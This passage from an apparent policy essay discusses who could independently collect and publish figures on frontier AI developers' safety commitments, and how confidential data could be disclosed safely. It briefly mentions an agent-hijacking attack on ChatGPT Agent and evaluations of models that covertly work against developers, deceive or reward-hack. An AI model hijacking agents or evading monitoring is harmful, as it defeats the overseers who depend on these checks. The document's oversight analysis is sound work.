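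The definitions will become outdated quickly, while official statistics change slowly by design. Potok (2024) writes in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* that changes in methods and classifications often take several years to enter US official statistics. A definition of a "run" might not last that long. If Company A replaced separate runs with agents that work for weeks and start hundreds of helpers, one run under the old definition might contain most of a team's activity.

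When this happens, the custodian should measure the same quarter under both definitions, publish both values and mark the break. If coverage is 90% under the old definition and 72% under the new one, readers can see that the 18-point gap comes from the definition. But they should not cut every earlier value by a fifth, because the helpers may have been rare a year before. METR's 14 re-estimated models provide this kind of overlap.

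Potok describes a faster route that some agencies use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces US national accounts, attaches "satellite accounts" to its main figures, where it can try other definitions without changing the main series. The Census Bureau labels some new products experimental, including a business survey with results every two weeks. A custodian could likewise keep a few stable indicators alongside an experimental series for newer practices. Potok also observes that the government set many of its statistical standards only after agencies had collected inconsistent data. With five developers, it should be possible to agree on what a run is before the first quarter begins, provided the agreement includes a review date.

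## Who could collect and publish the figures

The quarterly release described above needs a custodian that can obtain Company A's logs, understand them, and publish an unfavorable figure on the announced day. No existing organization could do all three for the frontier developers. Several meet some of these requirements, and the disputes over outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026 were mostly about the ones they don't meet.

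### What makes a custodian trustworthy

Five tests seem to cover most of what can go wrong.

1. The custodian has a mandate that it cannot lose for an unwelcome finding. An evaluator who works at a company's invitation knows, when writing up a bad quarter, that the company may not invite it back.
2. The measured companies do not control its money. A levy fixed by law passes this test even though the companies pay it, because no company can cut its share after a bad release. A negotiated fee fails.
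3. It can compel companies to give it access, or at least publish the fact that one refused. Publishing a refusal is much the weaker power, and it probably works only while some rivals cooperate.
4. Its staff know the systems well enough to notice when a computing cluster is missing from the logs.
5. It can publish without the company's approval, under confidentiality rules that both sides settled before anyone saw the data.

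Doing well on one test does not make up for failing another. For example, a well-funded, expert custodian is of little use if the company can remove the figure.

### Government bodies

A government statistical unit is funded by taxes and already publishes figures on a schedule and issues revisions. In the United States, its staff commit a felony if they disclose data they collected under a statutory pledge of confidentiality. That penalty may reassure a company more than a contract with a nonprofit would.

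Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reports that the US Labor Department has recently signed memorandums of understanding with technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. The companies share data on how businesses are using AI and where they expect adoption to go, and the department says it will make the findings public. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling explained that "the government does not have the data." The agreements show that large AI companies will give a government department non-public data without a new statute. But data on customers' use of AI and its effect on jobs are far less awkward for a developer to share than data on its own late security fixes, and a company that signed a memorandum can presumably stop cooperating.

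The main objection to a statistical unit is that its staff specialize in payrolls and prices, and it would need years, or many expensive recruits, before it could judge whether a monitoring log is complete. It is also vulnerable to political interference despite the rules meant to protect it, as the dismissal of August 2025 showed.

National AI institutes have the expertise to collect the figures, including testing skills that few statistical offices have. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both test frontier models before and after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a technique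 for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and would have let an outsider control the systems the agent could reach in that session.

However, OpenAI calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary. An institute that needs a company's goodwill to test its next model has a reason to be lenient when it publishes the company's compliance figures. Its mandate also depends on the government in power. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House favored letting the industry find ways to police itself.

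### Non-profit evaluators

METR, which takes donations but no payment from the companies it assesses, has come closest to acting as a custodian. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically and to cover companies rather than single models, much as a statistical series would. But the companies had to approve any non-public information METR disclosed, so a company could have kept out a figure it disliked.

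Some critics doubt METR's independence on other grounds. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top companies. Critics have also pointed to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have long worried about AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to the work.

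These ties are a weakness, but a custodian can manage them with ordinary rules on disclosure, recusal and waiting periods between jobs. An evaluator's dependence on being invited is harder to fix, and OpenAI's newest agreements show the problems it causes.

### What embedded assessors may see and say

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. Three are nonprofits or research groups that evaluate AI for safety risks, and the fourth, Goodfire, is a company that specializes in interpretability.

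| Assessor | Subject | Terms that matter most to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
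| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce does not have comparable access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four firms can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to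 talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment's scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI. On 4 December, EconoTimes, a small outlet, reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that Apollo also considers the limits on its work too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training."

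OpenAI still deserves credit for signing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says that nobody forced OpenAI to do this and that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The redaction terms are also better than those of the summer review by METR and Redwood Research, who, CNA reported, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the new agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

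Transluce has negotiated similar rights and will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. A custodian could adopt the practice of listing refused requests almost unchanged. The ban on results about internal-only models would be far more damaging to a custodian, since several of the indicators proposed above concern those models.

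The rule on what employees say is the most unusual. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ran agents on machines outside the monitoring system. If Apollo finds logs that show this, it can publish the claim. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a fair reason to want such a rule, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of what happened. But the rule also lets OpenAI block damaging testimony that Apollo can't establish independently.

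OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

A custodian would suffer less from these limits than Apollo, because it would compute its figures from records and wouldn't have to quote anyone. It would still need to talk freely to engineers, since they know which records exist. In the specimen release, the missing 450,000 runs came from a cluster that the job scheduler did not cover. An engineer could quickly point out a gap like that, but someone limited to the scheduler's data might never see it.

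Anthropic has promised more. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Dario Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavorable. METR's review of Anthropic, the first large test of such terms, was published with substantial redactions.

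Krywko also quotes two people who distrust the arrangement itself. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, but he fears that auditors with a desk and a badge will make friends at staff drinks and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The closeness that lets an outsider learn what is going on also makes it harder to report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for the arrangement because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedding can be necessary and still carry the risk of capture, which a custodian could reduce by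 rotating the people it sends and having different staff compute the published figure.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to employees is much less useful if they think they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

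Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him he was fired "because of the way I communicated with METR." In his statement in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no details and nothing in writing. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason for his firing a pretext.

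OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns, said it never does so, and declined to discuss individual cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

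Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the researchers know what their managers told them but are inferring the motive, and OpenAI has published no evidence for the breach it alleges. Under either account, the company and its employees disagreed about what an employee could tell an evaluator, and the employees lost their jobs. A custodian should have each company sign a list of what its staff may disclose, with the names of the people they may tell, and a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. This would also protect the company, because a leak would be easy to tell apart from an authorized answer.

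### An industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for testing frontier models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September.

FINRA is a private, non-profit organization that oversees US brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members fund most of its work through fees and fines. It can demand members' records, fine members or expel them, and an expelled firm can no longer deal in securities with the public. An AI body with the same powers would have better access to companies' records than any other candidate. It could also draw on the companies' engineers and change its definitions faster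 than a government agency.

FINRA's powers are effective because federal law requires nearly all brokers to join. If AI developers set up a similar body voluntarily, a member could leave when its figures looked bad. A body with five members paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left, whereas FINRA, with some 3,000 member firms, could lose almost any one of them without financial trouble. The members would also share an interest in lenient definitions, which outsiders would find harder to spot than special treatment for one company.

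Hassabis proposed testing models before deployment. His plan does not include publishing figures on whether companies keep their promises, so that would have to be added. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Rubio-Licht, argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behavior unless it is required to fix the problems they find.

### Licensed auditors

Some legislators would instead assign the work to professional auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Enrollment makes auditors easier to trace and discipline, but does not by itself show that they are competent.

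A profession can grow with demand more easily than a single nonprofit or agency, and the risk of losing a license gives an auditor a reason to risk displeasing a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for such a profession. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this plan, an audit should cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

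The plan grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller review of company-wide risks. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

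A custodian could use this scale in a statistical release to show, next to each figure, how far it had checked the data. Readers could then see whether an auditor had traced a coverage rate back to the machines or it had only been computed from exported logs. The scale also limits what custodians can claim for now, because a custodian that relies on auditors cannot exclude deliberate deception if no auditor can yet do so.

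Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, with continuous automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. To protect auditors' independence, they call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that prevent companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system but would also have to meet its standards.

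The old objection to auditors is that their clients choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of this model and the alternatives to it, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Experimental evidence from a different industry supports one alternative.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories used to choose and pay their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

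The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
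- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which real emissions would be unlikely to do by chance. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms audited plants under both systems during the same period and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so better auditors can't explain the result.

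The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment, the central pool and the rechecks each contributed.

Much of this should also apply to AI developers, because the problem was the auditors' incentives, and an AI auditor who needs repeat business has the same incentives. A custodian could keep a list of qualified evaluators, randomly assign one to each company each year, pay the evaluators from a common fund, and have a second team recompute a sample of the figures from the original logs.

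Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would be harder to apply to AI developers. A technician can put a probe in a chimney a few weeks after the auditor and get a comparable reading, but a second team working from a developer's logs would also miss anything the company had left out of them. Gujarat had a good number of audit firms, while only a handful of organizations can evaluate frontier models, and a developer may have sound security reasons to reject some of their staff. If there are four evaluators and a company objects to two of them, its evaluator can be drawn only from the other two. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could penalize the polluting plants that honest audits identified. Most promises by AI developers carry no penalty if broken, so honest figures might change their conduct much less.

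### Combining the candidates

| Candidate | Mandate | Money | Access | AI expertise | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical unit | Set by law, but politicians can remove its head | Taxes | Voluntary, unless a law compels it | Weak | Strong |
| National AI institute | Depends on the government of the day | Taxes | Voluntary agreements | Strong | Depends on the agreements |
| Non-profit evaluator | Depends on the company's invitation | Donations | As the company allows | Strong | Subject to redaction |
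| Industry body | Members can leave, unless a law binds them | Members' fees | A condition of membership | Strong | As members agree |
| Licensed auditors | The client can replace them | The client's fees | Required by law where audits are | Scarce | Often only to the client or regulator |

If reporting starts out voluntary, a non-profit evaluator looks like the best choice to run it, because it has the expertise and can begin without legislation. It would need to sign the same multi-year contract with every company, including a right to name any company that withdraws or withholds a figure. Donors would have to commit funding for the same period. The contracts should match so that the findings can be compared. OpenAI agreed different terms with each of four assessors, so their findings will be hard to compare even within that one company.

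Legislation could later compel cooperation that a nonprofit cannot get by asking. In September OpenAI backed a version of the FRONTIER Act that would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to a Politico report cited by Rubio-Licht. Such a statute could also impose a levy, assign auditors by lot, and give the custodian a right to the underlying records. The custodian should probably stay outside the department that enforces the promises, because a company that expects its figures to go straight to a prosecutor will have its lawyers answer every question, and engineers who know that a cluster is missing from the figures will stay quiet.

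## What can be published when the data are proprietary

A custodian with full access to a company's records would still have to decide how much to publish. Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can remove confidential information from the findings, and Anthropic has said that details it redacted from METR's review would help its rivals. Companies have several good reasons for secrecy, but some justify much more of it than others, and a company can cite any of them to hide a figure it dislikes.

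### Reasons for secrecy

| Reason | Example | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Which systems a monitor does not cover | Withholding the detail until the company closes the gap |
| Help to competitors | How a company divides its compute among projects | Delay, or a range in place of the exact figure |
| Staff privacy | How many people in a team of six are under investigation | Merging small groups |
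| Market-sensitive information | A sharp fall in monitoring at a listed company | Control over the timing of the release |
| Embarrassment | A high share of late security fixes | Nothing, if the figure shows whether the company kept a promise |

Security is the best reason for withholding something altogether, but it usually applies to details rather than overall figures. An attacker could use a list of unmonitored computing clusters, but would gain much less from learning that the company monitored 92% of its runs. Similarly, for tests in which an AI system tries to sabotage research, Chan and colleagues treat the overall share of attempts that a company catches as less sensitive than a breakdown of which kinds of attack work. Secrecy on security grounds should also expire. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a custodian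 could set a similar limit so that a company cannot keep a gap confidential by failing to fix it.

Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra of METR told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that companies do not want to reveal how quickly they gain insights into better algorithms because a high rate would lead competitors to pay more attention and try to copy them, while a low rate would embarrass the company and might discourage investors. Only the risk of copying justifies confidentiality. How a company divides its compute is also sensitive, because it shows rivals the size and productivity of its research. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute they used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. But such information loses value quickly in a fast-moving field, so delaying publication by a year would remove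 most of the harm.

There is also a safety argument for this kind of secrecy. If one company's figures showed that AI had greatly sped up its research, other companies might race to catch up. This is a serious concern for figures on the pace of research, but it has little bearing on figures that show whether a company fixes security flaws on time.

Staff privacy matters mainly when groups are small. A company can safely report that it investigated 12 of its 3,000 employees as possible insider threats, but not that it investigated one member of a named six-person team. Combining the figures for several teams solves this, and readers lose little information.

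Market sensitivity can even be a reason to publish a figure, because people who know it early could profit from it. Publishing it at a fixed time, as the US does with its payroll figures, makes it available to everyone at the same moment.

A company should not withhold a compliance figure because it is embarrassing, since the published series would then show only the commitments it kept. Companies will seldom admit that this is their reason, so the custodian should ask whether the company would object to publishing the same figure if it were good. For example, a company that advertises 100% monitoring is not protecting a trade secret when it withholds a figure of 75%.

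Shielding people from embarrassment sometimes produces better information. NASA runs a confidential system for pilots and other aviation staff to report their own mistakes, and many would probably stay silent otherwise. A custodian could likewise keep engineers' written accounts of incidents confidential, but it should still publish how many incidents each company had.

### How statistical agencies protect respondents

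US agencies start with a legal pledge. The *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act* (CIPSEA) lets them promise to use a respondent's answers only for statistics. According to FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3572*, an official or agent who willfully discloses protected data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Congress justified the law on the grounds that statistics become less accurate and less complete when the public trusts these pledges less, according to the official text on GovInfo. A separate clause, also on GovInfo, allows an agency to hand over confidential data so that prosecutors can pursue respondents who make false statements.

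A nonprofit custodian could not make this pledge on its own. CIPSEA covers employees of private organizations only if a federal agency has contracted them to do exclusively statistical work. Otherwise, a nonprofit would have to rely on ordinary contracts, and a court could order it to hand over the data.

Leaving out company names is not enough to keep the pledge. The law governing the US census bars any publication from which a reader could identify the data of a particular establishment, as the Census Bureau's *Title 13* sets out, and a reader can sometimes work out one company's figure from a total. To prevent this, many agencies use the p-percent rule, which sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook, recommends over the main alternative:

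*A total is unsafe if: total − largest value − second-largest value < p% of the largest value*

Suppose each value is the number of chips, in thousands, that a company uses for safety research, and the custodian sets p at 20.

| Companies' values | Total | Left after the two largest | 20% of the largest | Result | Second company's estimate of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 | 100 | 10 | 12 | Unsafe | 70 (17% too high) |
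| 60, 25, 10, 5 | 100 | 15 | 12 | Safe | 75 (25% too high) |

In the unsafe case, the second company knows that it has 30 of the 100, so it can work out that the largest has at most 70. The true value is 60, so an estimate of 70 is off by 17%, which is less than the 20% error the custodian wanted to guarantee. In the safe case, the total and the largest value are the same, but the fourth company makes the estimate less precise.

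The rule subtracts the second-largest value because the company that reported it can make the closest estimate of the largest. In an example from sdcTools, a total of 100,000 includes values of 50,000 and 49,000. The second company could subtract its own value from the total and estimate the largest as 51,000, which is only 2% too high. A simpler rule, which treated a total as safe if no company accounted for more than 90% of it, would allow this total to be published.

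Even a total that passes the p-percent rule can reveal a close estimate of one company's value to someone who knows two others. In the safe case above, a person who knew the values of 25 and 10 could estimate the largest as 65, an error of about 8%. sdcTools gives the example of a financial adviser with several clients, who might have this knowledge. For AI developers, it might be a cloud provider or an evaluator that works for more than one of them.

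British statisticians usually set p between 5% and 25%, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). They keep the exact value secret because it would help someone estimate a hidden number. UK law also forbids them to reveal the number of returns behind a production figure if it is below five. A group of five frontier developers would fall below that threshold if one company left.

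The usual remedy for an unsafe value is suppression, which means leaving it blank, but one blank is rarely enough. If five companies had 40 late security fixes in total and four of them had 5, 9, 12 and 6, the fifth must have had 8. To protect that value, the custodian would also have to hide either the total or another company's value. If it hid the 6, the public would know only that the two hidden values add up to 14, but each of those two companies could subtract its own value to find the other's. According to the Government Analysis Function, protecting one unsafe value can require up to three further suppressions. In this example, that would leave only one company's value published.

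Comparing two releases can also reveal a single company's figure. Suppose five companies have a total of 2,000 safety researchers, and one company then leaves the series. The custodian would want to restate the old total for the remaining four so that readers can compare it with later totals. If the restated total is 1,640, anyone can work out that the company that left had 360. With so few respondents, good statistical practice at a break in the series therefore conflicts with confidentiality.

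British statisticians prefer to round counts, often to multiples of five. A count of 23 normally becomes 20 or 25, and a published zero can mean anything from zero to four. This works well for the number of small shops in a district, but it would be a poor way to report serious AI incidents, because the difference between zero and four could be the most important fact in the release.

### Differential privacy and secure computation

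Newer methods offer more formal guarantees. Differential privacy, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, adds random noise to a result to limit how much any one respondent's answer can change the probability of publishing a given value. A parameter called epsilon sets that limit. When epsilon is 1, changing one company's answer can make a given value at most about 2.7 times as likely to be published.

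The amount of noise depends on how much one respondent could change the result. Suppose the custodian wants to publish the average share of runs that five companies monitored. Each share lies between 0 and 1, so one company can move the average by at most 1/5, or 0.2. The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero:

- Scale of the noise = 0.2 ÷ epsilon = 0.2
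- Standard deviation = √2 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28

The noise therefore has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. If the true average were 90%, about six in ten releases would be wrong by more than 10 points, and about three in ten would show coverage above 100%. With 5,000 respondents, the standard deviation would be about 0.03 points, too small to matter to most readers.

A quarterly series makes this worse, because every release reveals a little more and the values of epsilon add up. To keep the total for a year at 1, the custodian would have to give each quarter an epsilon of 0.25, which would raise the standard deviation to 113 points. No better algorithm will solve this problem, because differential privacy is meant to stop readers from learning much about any one respondent, and with five respondents they could learn a lot about each from an accurate average.

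Secure multi-party computation protects the inputs to a calculation rather than the result, so several parties can calculate something together without seeing each other's data. In the best-known public example, the Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to measure the pay gap between men and women. Employers were unwilling to give anyone their payroll data, so computer scientists at Boston University built a web tool that added up the figures without revealing them. In 2016, 69 employers used it to submit data on more than 112,000 employees. The results showed that women earned about 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

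Each employer's computer added a large random number to every figure. It sent the masked figure to the university, and the random number, encrypted, to the council. The same method would work for three AI companies reporting late security fixes:

| | True figure (stays with the company) | Random number (council) | Masked figure (university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6 | 412 | 418 |
| Company B | 11 | 275 | 286 |
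| Company C | 3 | 630 | 633 |
| Total | 20 | 1,317 | 1,337 |

The university has only the last column, and the council has only the column before it. They can subtract one total from the other to get 20, but neither can learn any company's figure unless they pool their data. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so a masked figure gives no hint of the true one.

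AI companies could use secure computation to produce a joint total even if they could not agree on anyone to trust with their data. However, the total itself can still reveal information about an individual company. Secure computation would not prevent the companies from producing the unsafe total of 100 in the earlier example.

The other limitation, which is more serious for a custodian, is that secure computation hides the inputs but does not verify them. If Company B had typed 1 instead of 11, the total would have been 10 and nobody could have traced the error. The Boston researchers could have their tool flag implausible entries before an employer submitted them, but they could not check the payroll afterward. Employers also had little reason to lie, because the published gap revealed nothing about any individual employer.

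Cryptography offers partial remedies. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a number without revealing it, and an auditor could later check that number against the company's records. Companies could also use secure computation to show the public which of them are above a threshold without revealing their values. In both cases, someone still has to check the figures against the company's logs. Once the custodian has staff inside the company who can do that, encrypting the figures adds little.

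### Industry totals and individual companies

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra suggested that companies might report their data to a third party, which would publish an anonymized industry-wide figure. These data would include the share of code changes that AI systems mostly wrote and mostly reviewed, and the most worrying cases of a model misbehaving inside a company. She doubted this would solve every problem, because there are so few companies that people could guess whose data was whose.

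The arithmetic of the p-percent rule supports her doubt. Industry-wide figures have a deeper problem for checking commitments, because each company keeps or breaks its own promise. Suppose five companies have promised to monitor all their tool-using runs. Four do so, while the fifth, which accounts for a tenth of all the runs, monitors only 60% of its own. Coverage for the industry is then 96%. That looks respectable, but one company has broken its promise badly and readers can't tell which. The four that kept theirs get no credit, and the fifth has little reason to improve, because it would share the benefit with its rivals.

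An industry-wide average can still establish compliance when it is close to 100%. If the simple average of five companies' coverage rates is 98%, none of them can be below 90%, because the average would then be under 98% even if the other four had perfect coverage. An average of 80% shows far less, since all five companies may have monitored 80% of their runs, or four may have monitored every run and the fifth none.

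Totals are much more useful when the question is about the whole industry or economy. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively US industries and regions use generative AI, based on usage counts that AI providers would anonymize and add up before sharing. Its readers would be interested in law firms or factories in general, so they would lose little by not seeing any one customer's usage.

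Cotra's main concern, whether AI is greatly speeding up AI research, is partly about the whole industry, but the company furthest ahead matters most. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast at four companies and 3 times as fast at a fifth, the average of 1.56 would hide the threefold speedup. The custodian could publish the highest value without naming the company, though people would probably guess correctly.

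The original text of CIPSEA, the US confidentiality law enacted in the *E-Government Act of 2002*, classes as "nonstatistical" any use of identifiable data that affects a particular respondent's rights, privileges or benefits, including regulatory and law-enforcement uses. A CIPSEA pledge makes companies willing to supply honest data, but a federal unit that had collected monitoring logs under it could not then tell the public that Company A had broken its promise. To name companies in its results, a government custodian would have to tell them of that plan before collecting the data, or get their consent.

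### Ways to publish a company's figure

A pass or fail is the least revealing result that can be published about a single company. If the commitment has a clear threshold, this result shows whether the company complied and gives competitors almost no information. However, it doesn't show how far the company is above or below the threshold.

Reporting a number in bands preserves more information. The custodian could report the number of people with access to model weights as under 50, 50 to 199, or 200 and over, which would show a large expansion without giving an attacker a precise count. But a rise from 50 to 199 would not appear in the published figure, while a rise from 199 to 200 could look like a large expansion. The custodian should publish the exact percentage for monitoring coverage, since it is of little use to a rival or an attacker.

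Delaying publication works best for commercial secrets, and banking has a good precedent. Banks fear that borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility will make them look weak. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve has published each borrower's name and the amount about two years later. The delay protects a bank during a crisis but still allows it to be held to account later.

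A two-year delay would be too long for AI, because the models and monitoring systems would no longer be in use. A custodian could instead publish a pass-or-fail result or a range each quarter and the exact figure a year later. If a company had promised to give at least 10% of its research compute to safety, readers would learn within weeks whether it had done so, and a year later whether the share was 10.2% or 25%. They could then also check that the earlier result was right, which would discourage the custodian from being lenient.

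Developers could also give the full data to a restricted audience and a summary to the public. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, a written account of the Cotra interview, compares this to a central bank's power to demand confidential information from banks to assess risks to the financial system. Company lawyers would object less to this than to publication, and an agency with this access could see details that would be dangerous to release.

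Cotra thinks reporting to a government is better than reporting to nobody but probably much worse than publishing. Researchers are still working out which indicators matter, and she doubts that an agency with 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly and well enough. She also thinks a warning about runaway AI progress would have to start a conversation across society, as happened with COVID-19. A well-known skeptic who changed his mind after looking at public data would persuade people whom an official could not.

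Her argument is strongest for figures whose meaning experts dispute, such as those on the pace of research. It is weaker for late security fixes, which a small, competent staff can count. An arrangement at Britain's Office for National Statistics would also meet part of her objection. Accredited researchers can analyze detailed census records in a secure setting, and staff check the results before anything leaves. A custodian could admit outside AI researchers on similar terms. Because many of them have worked for a frontier developer or might want to, the custodian would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

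The quality of a public summary depends on the rules for writing it. The custodian should write the summary itself and list every figure it omits and why. Readers would learn much more from "Withheld for security until 30 June" than from a blank space, and a company would find it harder to use the same excuse for two years.

### Consent as part of the promise

The simplest solution is for companies to agree to publication. UK law allows official statisticians to publish figures that would identify a business if the business consents in writing. In the US, CIPSEA allows an agency to use identifiable data for non-statistical purposes if the respondent gives informed consent and the agency's head approves, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 44, §3572*.

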